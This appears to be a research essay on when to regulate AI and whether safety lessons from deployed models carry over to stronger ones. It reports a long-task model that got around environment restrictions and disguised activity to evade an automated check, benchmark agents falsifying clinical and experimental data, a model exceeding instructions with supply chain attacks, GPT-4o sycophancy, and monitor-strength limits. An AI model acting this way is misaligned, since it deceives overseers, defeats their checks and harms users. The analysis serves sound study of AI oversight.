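Chatbot companies could in principle use their own products to rally users against regulation. *Are We All Amazon Primed?* (Culpepper and Thelen, 2020) describes the "platform power" of large companies through which great numbers of consumers get goods, services and information. Policymakers defer to such companies largely because consumers are loyal to them and may turn against a politician who threatens a service they rely on. *Uber wants to limit its drivers' rights in California*, an interview with Thelen on the political science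 site Good Authority, also cites Google, which used its own services to lobby Australians against laws that would make it pay for news. A company with an app on everyone's phone can show its users a political message at almost no cost, which removes much of the difficulty of organising a large group.

Pierson thinks a political interest, once formed, is often harder to reverse than an economic one. Bad laws rarely face the kind of competition that takes customers from badly run firms. Voters pay attention only occasionally and struggle to tell which policy caused which result, and politicians tend to think about the next election. Groups in power can also change the rules in their favour. Most political systems make it easier to block a change than to pass one, which works against new limits on AI in a country that has few but would also help preserve limits that a legislature had passed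 early.

### The race between regulators and the industry

Steven Callander, a political economist at Stanford, brings these ideas together in *Regulating AI* (2025), a chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research. He describes regulation as a race in which policymakers try to learn what the right rules are before the industry becomes strong enough to stop them.

For an established technology, Callander argues, a government can simply impose the best rules before the industry grows. With AI, nobody knows the best rules yet, and people learn about a technology's effects on society mostly by using it. He therefore assumes that learning speeds up as the industry grows, which is close to OpenAI's own premise. He adds that growth also brings the industry political power, which it can use to prevent the policymaker from intervening. In earlier economic models, researchers assumed either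 that adoption was reversible or that it wasn't. In Callander's model, adoption becomes harder to reverse over time because of the same growth that produces the learning.

Market power doesn't convert into political power at a fixed rate. Callander's starting point is that elected officials care about votes, so an industry is powerful to the extent that it can deliver them, which depends on four things:

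1. **Numbers**, meaning the votes within the industry and among its suppliers and customers. AI developers have few employees for their size, so most of their numbers would have to come from businesses that use or supply them.
2. **Message**, or how sympathetic the public is. An industry that people associate with better medicine has an easier time than one they associate with layoffs.
3. **Money**. Callander gives the warning example of the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor in the 2024 US elections.
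4. **Coverage**, or where the votes are under the electoral rules. Jobs at data centres spread over many districts could be worth more politically than the same number in San Francisco.

Widespread deployment probably strengthens a developer politically mainly by giving it more supporters in more places. A developer with only a few rich customers could have plenty of money and still be unable to deliver many votes.

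The chapter also argues that early entrants can lock in their technology. The first companies in the market are also the first to gain political influence. If a newcomer with a different technical approach threatens to overtake them, they can lobby for standards that favour their own. Newcomers who expect this will stay close to the established approach so that such standards can't be used against them, and other approaches go unexplored. Callander treats this as a loss of innovation, but it could also reduce safety. For example, a later company that finds a way to build models whose reasoning is much easier to inspect might have trouble getting approval if the official tests assume today's designs.

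This argument suggests some caution about companies that ask for regulation, because an early entrant can want rules that suit its own methods and burden its rivals. In November, OpenAI proposed making progress past capability thresholds depend on adequate safeguards. Whether that proposal is such a rule depends on its details.

Callander suggests two remedies. The first is to give authority over AI to an independent agency, preferably before the industry is strong, so that market power doesn't become political power. He asks readers to imagine how finance would look if the US had created its consumer protection bureau before the misconduct of the 2000s. An agency is partly protected from political pressure because changing its mandate takes new legislation, though the industry may still capture it. The second remedy is to shape the industry to keep the sources of power from accumulating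 in the same firms, for instance by separating the companies with the most money from those with the most jobs and the most popular products. If the firms then compete politically as well, their lobbying may reveal things about the technology that policymakers would not otherwise learn.

The chapter is short and has no equations or estimates, so it can't show who is winning the race. It also contains little on the possibility that public alarm will grow faster than the industry's influence.

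### Dependence in the long run

The mechanisms so far make limits on AI harder to impose. Some writers expect them eventually to leave people unable to control AI at all. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on AI and national security, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe how this could happen. Companies that refuse to rely on AI for decisions fall behind those that do. Once AI-managed operations set the pace of business, people need still more AI to keep up, and human oversight looks like a delay. Over time, AI goes from writing emails to running departments and supply chains too complicated for any person to manage. People lose the skills they would need to take over again, and switching the systems off would destroy their livelihoods. Nobody ever decides to give up control, because each step is a sensible way to save time or money.

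They compare this to power grids, which nobody can shut down without immense harm. The comparison supports their point about off switches, but it also shows a limit of the argument. Governments depend completely on electricity and still regulate the companies that supply it, in some places including the prices they charge. Dependence on a service can even be the reason for regulating it. So the argument applies most strongly to measures that require turning AI off, and less to inspections, reporting duties or a ban on releasing new models.

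The paper's own advice illustrates the pressure it describes. Hendrycks and colleagues warn about dependence on AI, but they also advise states to strengthen their economies and armed forces with it, and they call careful integration of AI into military command increasingly essential. They may be right on both counts. The problem is hard because a country can foresee growing dependence and still have good reasons to deploy more AI.

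Kulveit and colleagues argue more generally that the economy, culture and the state serve human interests partly because people can vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to function. A government that needs its citizens to pay taxes and staff its offices has a reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content. If AI does the work and produces the revenue, that reason weakens, even if elections continue. Companies that profit from automation can also use the money to influence politics and culture, and the resulting rules and attitudes make further automation easier. This could all happen through incremental improvements in AI, without any model seizing power or deceiving anyone. But it would require AI that can replace people across most of the economy, so today's deployment would be at most an early stage.

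Jedlička objects that accounts like this one include only feedback that makes things worse. They depict people sliding towards disaster with little opposition, whereas disruptive technologies have repeatedly provoked organised resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, as did farm workers in the 1830s, and American screenwriters have demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that the workers now under threat are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. He also doubts that every country will follow the same path, because the European Union and China, for example, have very different institutions from the United States.

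This is a good reason not to treat the outcome as inevitable. If deployment creates opponents as well as supporters, the ability to impose limits need not fall steadily, and it could rise after enough people have lost their jobs. But the historical cases are better evidence that people will resist than that they will succeed. Jedlička himself notes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and that unrest can strengthen the existing order if the authorities suppress it. Resistance may also have goals other than controlling successors. For example, a union can win a rule that keeps AI out of a script without affecting what any developer trains next.

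Jedlička also concedes much to the other side. He expects that employees, suppliers and entrepreneurs whose income depends on AI could form a bloc of "AI-loyalists", and that some people attached to AI companions could become public advocates for AI. He thinks events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any backlash.

### When to act

A simple calculation combines the two views. To limit stronger models effectively, regulators must know what to do and still be able to do it. The chance of effective limits is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second. The figures here are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

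Early on, regulators know little but face little opposition. If there is a 0.2 chance that they know what to do and a 0.9 chance that they can do it, their chance of success is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. After some years of use, the figures might be 0.5 and 0.7, which gives 0.35. Later still, regulators understand the problem well but the industry is strong, so the figures might be 0.8 and 0.3, which gives 0.24. With these numbers, regulators do best to act in the middle period, even though they would know more later and face less opposition earlier.

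Waiting helps as long as the chance of knowing (K) grows by a larger factor than the chance of being able to act (A) shrinks. Between the first and second moments, K grows by a factor of 2.5 and A shrinks by a factor of about 1.3, so their product nearly doubles. Between the second and third, K grows by a factor of only 1.6 while A shrinks by a factor of about 2.3, so the product drops by about a third. If both change smoothly, the best moment to act comes when K's percentage growth rate has fallen to A's percentage rate of decline.

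Changing either rate moves the best moment:

| Assumption | Chance of knowing what to do (early, later, later still) | Chance of being able to do it | Chance of effective limits | Best moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 | 0.18, 0.35, 0.24 | Later |
| Power erodes faster | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.18, 0.15, 0.08 | Early |
| Power erodes more slowly | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.18, 0.40, 0.48 | Later still |
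| Regulators learn more slowly | 0.2, 0.24, 0.3 | 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 | 0.18, 0.17, 0.09 | Early |
| Most lessons come late | 0.2, 0.3, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 | 0.18, 0.21, 0.27 | Later still |
| Most lessons come early | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 | 0.63, 0.56, 0.27 | Early |

Regulators should act early both when they learn very slowly and when they already know most of what they need, since in either case they would learn little more by waiting. The highest figure in the table, 0.63, is for regulators who learn a lot before the industry has grown. Callander hopes an independent agency would bring about roughly the case in which power erodes slowly. A legislature can secure the authority to act while that is still easy and leave the detailed rules until regulators know more.

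The calculation leaves out harm that occurs during the wait, which is a reason to act somewhat earlier than the table suggests. It also treats limits as a single decision, although a government can pass a modest rule and revise it. Strictly, the second number should be the chance that regulators can act given that they know what to do, because the two may be connected. For example, a shocking accident could both teach regulators what is wrong and give them public support. An industry that conceals evidence could reduce both chances.

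It also describes the passage of time, but the amount and kind of use are probably what matter. If a few hundred vetted organisations can discover most of a model's failures, regulators could learn a lot while few people depend on it. But if the important failures appear only among hundreds of millions of users, regulators can't learn about them before many people come to depend on the model.

Regulators' odds are worse with a stronger successor. Suppose regulators act at the middle moment, but only half of what they know about current models applies to the new one. Their chance of knowing what to do falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the chance of effective limits falls from 0.35 to about 0.18, no better than if they had acted at the start. The industry's money and political contacts, however, help it as much in a dispute over the new model as over the old one.

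## Whether lessons carry over to stronger models

The halving in that example was an assumption. Nobody has directly measured how much of what people learn from one model applies to the next. But in 2026 OpenAI published an unusually detailed account of a new model failing in ways the company's existing tests had missed, and researchers have begun running the same safety tests on successive models.

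### A model built for long tasks

In the first half of 2026, some OpenAI staff used a model that could work by itself for very long periods. The same model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) explains what went wrong when staff used the model.

Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction in their working environment. This one often kept looking for a way around it. In one case it was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had been told to post results only on the company's internal chat, but the contest's rules required a public submission. The model followed the contest's rules and got past the restrictions that should have stopped it. In another case it tried to obtain other systems' private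 solutions to its problem, and disguised part of its activity so that an automated check wouldn't block it. It told the user, and stated in its reasoning, that it was avoiding the check.

Many existing safeguards checked one action at a time. Over a task lasting hours or days, each action can seem acceptable while the whole sequence produces a result nobody would have approved.

OpenAI paused access and turned the failures it had seen into new evaluations. It found that a model that did better on them also behaved more safely in real use. It had noticed that its models got worse at remembering instructions as tasks grew longer, so it trained this one to remember them. It also built a monitor that reviews the entire history of a task and can pause the work and alert the user, and it made long sessions easier for users to inspect. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which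 the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited access, and after several weeks it had seen no serious circumvention.

A pessimist can point out that OpenAI had been releasing models for about seven years, and the tests that came out of that experience still missed these failures. The failures also came from the model's persistence, which was new. In the contest case, earlier models had looked obedient, but they had stayed within the restrictions at least partly because they couldn't find a way past them and gave up.

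On the optimistic reading, nobody needed to predict the failures, because staff were watching, someone could stop the model, and the company then repaired it. This worked even though no test existed for that kind of failure. OpenAI concludes that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior" and that developers should pair testing with close monitoring and the ability to roll back.

Both readings seem right, because the old tests transferred badly but the procedure transferred well. The evidence for the procedure is still weaker than OpenAI's conclusion suggests. The lessons came from limited internal use, not from a public release. OpenAI gives no counts of runs or failures, so it's unclear what "considerably more" means. It also notes that a model won't necessarily repeat the same misbehaviour in a replay. One of the low-severity misses was a command that would have stopped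 every process the model had permission to stop, and it did no damage because it timed out.

The pause also couldn't undo the spread of the model's method. Staff quickly closed the model's public contest entry, but other contestants had already seen it, and several later records used the method, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. This leak was harmless, but a dangerous method would have been just as hard to recall.

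### How large the steps are

OpenAI's argument for learning by deployment assumes that each model is only somewhat stronger than the last. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, questioned this assumption in an interview for *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025). He said iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often, with minor changes each time, but that some of OpenAI's systems could differ significantly from its earlier ones. He was not convinced by the company's claim that each system would differ little from the last.

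The Epoch Capabilities Index gives a rough way to check. It combines results from many benchmarks into one score, on which GPT-5 gets 150. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen along a straight line by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. For most of that period, OpenAI's main models came close to what Trager asked for:

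| Model | Release | Index score | Change from the model before |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 149.6 | −0.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 153.3 | +3.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 156.5 | +3.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 158.7 | +2.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | +2.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 169 | +8 |

The last step, a rise of 8 points, is more than twice as large as any of the others. The uncertainty range for a single model is often five or six points wide, so the small differences in the table mean little, but this rise is harder to dismiss.

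The same break shows up across the industry. From late April to late July 2026, the leading models all scored between 161 and 163. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that GPT-6 Astra then reached 169, and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 on November 9. Extending the earlier trend to November gives about 167, so Fable 5.2 arrived roughly half a year early. They caution that its score is just one data point.

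An earlier jump doesn't appear in Epoch's public series. Between February and April 2026, Anthropic went from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview, a gain of about 8 points on Anthropic's own version of the index. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reads this gain off a graph and estimates that one of that size usually takes about six months.

These could be random variation, but there is some evidence that progress has sped up. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined Anthropic's internal research for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reports METR's main estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3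 times. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Faster progress makes Trager's condition harder to meet. The size of a step is roughly the rate of progress multiplied by the time between releases. At 14 points a year, a company that releases a model every two months takes steps of about 2.3 points. If the rate doubles, the company has to release a model every month to keep the steps that small, which leaves it half as long to learn from each release.

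### From never to always

A general index can also hide larger jumps in particular abilities. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy to test whether models can break into a well-defended target. The network has stronger security than AISI's earlier test networks and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while both Astra models succeeded in every completed run. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the counts as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

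The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these tests, and the network had no active defenders. A setup error also gave the models some extra access at the start. So the result doesn't show that a real company's network would be as easy to compromise. These limitations probably matter less for the comparison between model generations.

A sudden jump like this can come from steady improvement in the underlying skills. Suppose an attack has 20 steps and fails if any one of them fails. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time will complete the attack less than once in a thousand tries. At 90% per step, it succeeds about 12% of the time, and at 99%, about 82%.

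Results from the security company Irregular fit this explanation. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* uses a set of 226 hacking challenges grouped by difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol already solved 34 of them, and GPT-6 Astra solved 86, a large improvement that still left most of them unsolved. Mathematics scores show a similar pattern. On the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10%, GPT-5.5 later reached about 75%, and Claude Fable 5 then reached 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

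If the underlying skills improve steadily, testers who measure them should get some warning, which supports the gradual view. But a company under attack cares about whether the attacker gets in, and that changed abruptly. A defender who had studied only GPT-5.6 Sol would have learned about an attacker that couldn't break into this network. The testers didn't foresee the timing either. The institute spent five months building Zero Energy, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote in a post that Constantin quotes, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

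High scores can also exaggerate practical ability. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, including the two that lead Epoch's index. The recent jump may therefore be smaller in ordinary use than on benchmarks. This is less reassuring about hacking, where the models AISI tested completed the whole task.

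### The same safety tests on successive models

If developers learn from each release and the lessons carry over, newer models should generally behave better than older ones on the same tests, but the results so far are mixed.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025), later updated with models from 2026, provides the most direct comparison. It has 40 simulated work tasks in which an AI agent is under pressure to hit a target and can do so by breaking a rule. In one, the agent has to invite 50 eligible patients to join a clinical trial. Only 30 qualify, but the agent can edit the records of the other 25. One model changed their lab results and called this correcting data entry errors.

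Li and colleagues ran the tasks on older and newer models from nine product families. The share of runs with serious misconduct fell in five families and rose in four. Most of these changes could be due to chance, but two were clear increases: from 6.3% for GPT-5.1 to 21.2% for GPT-5.5, and from 40.0% for Grok 4.1 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. In three of the five families where misconduct became less common, it also became measurably less severe.

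The GPT result counts against OpenAI's argument. OpenAI released several models between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 and had hundreds of millions of users to learn from, yet the rate of misconduct on this test more than tripled. OpenAI may have fixed other problems that the test doesn't cover. The scenarios are also artificial, and other AI models scored the results without human checking. But the result is decent evidence that safety doesn't improve automatically with each release. Claude Opus's rate, by contrast, fell from 1.3% to zero, so whatever Anthropic did to prevent this misconduct seems to have worked on both generations.

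Good behaviour didn't even carry over reliably between similar jobs. Li and colleagues gave the models two nearly identical tasks, both checking experimental data against a statistical threshold. The models manipulated the data in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal submission and in 4.5% when preparing a grant renewal. If a change of setting can affect the same model this much, one generation's record is weak evidence of how the next will behave.

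*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) measures how often harmful requests succeed on eight model releases from four families. The success rate rose by 8% for GPT models and 10% for Claude models, and fell by 7% for Mistral's Pixtral models and 5% for Alibaba's Qwen models. The GPT models got slightly better at resisting requests in text alone but much worse when the request included images, which suggests that progress on one kind of input may not protect another. Claude remained the safest family and Pixtral the riskiest. Differences between developers thus seem more stable than the safety of any one developer's models, which is consistent with the idea that a company's methods last longer than its individual fixes.

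Other research tests whether the fixes hold up. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) examines an extra stage of training, added before a model's final training, that is meant to give the model good motivations. The method helped under favourable conditions, but it generalised inconsistently to behaviour that the researchers couldn't demonstrate to the model directly, and small amounts of conflicting data later in training could override it. This is worrying for anyone hoping to train a successor to behave well in situations nobody has seen yet, although the experiments covered only three model families and mostly one simple setting. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) reports that adding the same scaffold raised one model to the top score on a safety-related measure but left another model's score unchanged.

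Wide use can also shape later models in ways nobody intended. If developers train new models on data from the use of old ones, users' choices about which outputs to keep and share act as a hidden reward. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) warns that this reward could conflict with the developer's safety training and push later models in the opposite direction. The concern is theoretical rather than an observed failure, but it means deployment could make a successor less safe even while the developer learns from that deployment.

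The best evidence that lessons carry over comes from OpenAI's work on GPT-6 Astra, which followed the failures of the long-task model. OpenAI reused attacks from earlier testing to check that the new model resisted them. It reports that GPT-6 Astra is much more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol and also stays within its authorised tasks better. In the company's own tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

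It's unclear how much of this came from deployment. OpenAI credits new training techniques for the higher refusal rate, and it might have developed them without any users. The improvement was also incomplete. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that independent tests still found the model exceeding its instructions. Nor did the improvement guarantee that the next version would be safe, since OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after that model failed safety tests.

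### Which lessons depend on the old model's weaknesses

A lesson is more likely to carry over to a stronger model if it doesn't depend on what the old model couldn't do. Habits and institutions should therefore carry over fairly well. A company that has learned to log what its models do, report failures promptly and pause a model without a long internal argument can do the same with a stronger one. It also keeps the experience its staff gained from investigating failures, as long as they stay.

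Some of these habits have already lasted through a very large rise in capability. Nolan reports that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, wrote on X that the company had released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 and shared lessons at each stage. GPT-2 could barely write a few coherent paragraphs. Seven years later, OpenAI took a similar approach with its long-task model, limiting access at first, observing, and gradually expanding access.

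Rules can also carry over if they refer to what a model can do rather than to a particular model. OpenAI's safety policy has a "Critical" threshold for hacking, which a model reaches if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, fell below it. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that the upcoming Astra model would reach it. OpenAI had set the threshold when no model came close, and could still use it to flag Astra before release. Similarly, a regulator that can demand incident reports from any developer can demand them for a successor, while a law that lists particular tests will become outdated when those tests do.

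Monitoring tools carry over only partly. In experiments that METR (2026) summarised, one model reviewed another's actions to detect whether it was secretly pursuing a second task. The monitor's success rate depended on the relative strength of the two models. A monitor that works well today could therefore miss much more if the developer upgrades only the model it watches. The software for collecting and reviewing task histories would remain useful, but the developer would need a stronger monitor. It would then have to decide how far to trust that monitor, which again raises the question of whether lessons from weaker models carry over.

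Particular fixes are less durable, because a filter for one kind of request, or a block on one route out of a restricted environment, addresses what the old model tried. Test scores also lose their value, because a test that every new model passes no longer distinguishes between them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also say in their title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". GPT-6 Astra came about two months after GPT-5.6 Sol and passed a test that Sol failed. Building that test took more than twice as long as the gap between the two models.

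Trust is probably the most dangerous thing to carry over. A model that has never broken into a company's network may be unwilling or unable to do so, and its record looks the same either way. Once a successor is clearly able to, the old record is weak evidence of whether it will. Yet a manager who has watched several generations of an agent behave well is likely to give the next one more access and less supervision.

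### What would settle the question

An experiment could measure the share of lessons that carries over. Before releasing a new model, a developer would give an outside body a copy of its tests and monitors for the previous model. The outside body would run them unchanged on the new model. After six months, it would count the serious failures discovered and calculate what share the old tools had caught. It would do the same with tests that researchers had built without deployment data.

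If the old tools caught 80% of serious failures after steps of two or three points on Epoch's index, and about as many after a jump like GPT-6 Astra's, that would be strong evidence that lessons carry over. If they caught 80% after small steps but only 20% after a jump, Trager would be right, and deployment would prepare developers only while successive models were close in capability. If the tests built without deployment data did equally well, the lessons might still carry over, but they wouldn't be a reason to release models.

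A few generations would give a rough answer at best, and the count would leave out failures that nobody had noticed. Some of the work has begun. METR (2025) aims to establish scaling laws for automated monitors, which could show how quickly a monitor loses accuracy as the model it watches gets stronger. OpenAI also has the evaluations it built from the long-task model's failures. It could publish how GPT-6 Astra did on them before any further training aimed at those failures, and how many of Astra's later failures those evaluations would have caught.

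## How wide a release the lessons require

Even if lessons from one model carry over to the next, a developer may not need hundreds of millions of users to learn them. The number it needs depends partly on how rare the important failures are.

### How many uses it takes to see a rare failure

Suppose a model fails in some particular way with probability p each time someone uses it, and the uses are independent. The chance of n uses without this failure is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) for small p. Since e^(−3) is about 5%, about 3/p uses give a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

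| The failure happens once in | Uses needed for a 95% chance of seeing it | Chance of seeing it in 10,000 uses | Chance of seeing it in 3 million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 uses | 3,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 100,000 uses | 300,000 | 10% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 million uses | 3 million | 1% | 95% |
| 100 million uses | 300 million | 0.01% | 3% |

A company that runs 10,000 internal sessions will almost certainly miss a one-in-a-million failure. In a product that handles a billion requests a day, that failure would happen about a thousand times daily.

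But 3 million uses isn't many for a consumer product. If each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users had one conversation a week, they would reach 3 million in about 25 minutes. Ten thousand volunteers having ten sessions a day would need a month. For failures of this frequency, a developer that releases to a billion people instead of ten thousand mostly learns the same thing sooner, and exposes many more people to the failure in the meantime.

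Somebody also has to notice the failure. If users and monitors flag only one case in a hundred, the developer needs a hundred times as many uses to learn of a failure, or 300 million for a one-in-a-million failure. Better monitoring can therefore substitute for a wider release.

Developers may also be able to forecast rare failures from small tests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each test question was to produce a harmful answer, even if the model would usually refuse. The highest of these probabilities rises fairly predictably as the number of questions grows, so they could extrapolate from a small test to a large deployment. They used 900 questions to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is a wide margin, but such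 a forecast is much more informative than a small test in which nothing goes wrong.

### What the formula leaves out

An attacker who gets a refusal rewrites the request and tries again, and may publish whatever works. A failure that ordinary users would meet once in a million sessions can then happen nearly every time an attacker wants it to. Jones and colleagues tested only attackers who don't adapt. A release to trusted partners reveals little about attackers, although a developer can pay people to act as attackers.

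Failures that affect only unusual users are also hard to find. Suppose one user in a thousand is in a mental health crisis, and the model fails in one in a thousand of their sessions, or about one in a million sessions overall. If the developer's early testers are all software engineers in good health, they won't find the failure however many sessions they run. But clinicians who realistically imitate people in crisis should find it in about 3,000 sessions, whereas a random sample of users would need about 3 million.

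Developers usually choose their own early testers, which is a weakness of limited release. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral "staged release board" choose them instead, to uncover a wider range of uses. Auditors would also have less reason to fear losing access for reporting something unflattering.

The formula doesn't apply to diffusion effects, which arise only when many people use the same model. If a million job applicants have one model write their cover letters, employers may be unable to tell the applicants apart even if every letter is good. A developer could learn about this by giving the model to every applicant and employer in one town, but such a trial wouldn't reveal a harm that depends on national or global scale.

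### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes between February and November 2019, starting with the smallest, which had 124 million parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights), and ending with the largest, which had about 1.5 billion. It staged the release to allow time to analyze risks and benefits as the models got larger, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). Because OpenAI published the weights each time, it couldn't take back a model it had released, but it could still decide not to release the next one.

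Most of the reported findings came from a small number of researchers. Four outside research organisations studied the full model before its release, as OpenAI reported that August. By November, OpenAI could report that:

- People surveyed by Cornell University rated the credibility of the largest model's text at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next largest, which was already public. OpenAI became more inclined to publish the largest model because the difference was so small.
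- Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist positions.
- OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the largest model's text, which the company considered too low for the detector to work alone.

The main finding from the public stages was that OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The other findings required access to the model but not a public release.

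Staging also provided less time than scheduled. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Stability AI later planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

Miles Brundage, who took part in the discussions about releasing GPT-2, objected in 2025 when OpenAI attributed its caution over the model to its earlier expectation of a sudden jump to AGI. In posts that Nolan quotes, he wrote that the release "was 100% consistent" with iterative deployment, and that none of the caution came from expecting a jump. He was more worried that OpenAI was portraying safety concerns as alarmist, so that people would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger to stop a release.

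Brundage seems right about the history. OpenAI's plan in 2019 was to release a model, watch how people used it, and reconsider if partners found something bad or someone misused it. That plan would have made sense whether or not progress was continuous. It's harder to tell whether the caution was necessary. GPT-2 may have been harmless, or it may have been too weak to be worth abusing. OpenAI wrote at the time that misuse would become more likely as outputs became more coherent.

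Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, gave another reason for releasing models in stages. He told MIT Technology Review in 2019 that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. In an essay quoted in Willison's *GPT-2 five years later* (2024), Clark wrote that well-founded forecasts of harm eventually come true, but that people are bad at predicting the harm's timing, scale and severity. He meant this partly as a warning against basing policy on imagined risks. It also supports staged release, because a developer can release in stages without knowing when the harm will come.

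### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an updated version of its model GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily, including when they had irrational doubts or wanted to do something impulsive. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces this to several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

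OpenAI had already tried the update on a small number of users, who liked it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that these users were also more likely to come back every day. The result was misleading because the test measured whether people liked the model, and people like flattery. A test on a million users would have measured the same thing more precisely and been just as misleading.

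OpenAI acknowledged that some expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off, but wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report more specific warnings. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users, and three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. By either account, OpenAI had a warning before the launch but gave more weight to users' ratings. It had no sycophancy test in its launch process, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

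Users complained right after the launch. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began a full rollback on Monday, April 28, which took about a day. This quick response is a fair example of the public correcting a developer. But the failure wasn't rare, so OpenAI needed a better test more than it needed more users. If a model flatters people absurdly in one conversation out of ten, a tester has a 95% chance of seeing it within about 30 conversations.

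Wide use seems more necessary for detecting effects on mental health. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people. A random group of 4,300 users would probably include at least one such person. But the developer would also have to work out whether the chatbot had contributed to the symptoms, because some people with psychosis will use any popular product.

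That requires comparing groups. Suppose one version of a model leaves the share at 0.07% and another doubles it. A randomised trial would need about 34,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of evidence. If the second version raised the share only to 0.08%, the trial would need more than a million people in each group, yet the increase would still mean 80,000 more people among 800 million users. So a small release can't reveal some harms, even with well-chosen testers.

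For a long time, however, OpenAI didn't search its users' many conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. In spring 2025 its investigators were looking for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations instead. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalised and three died.

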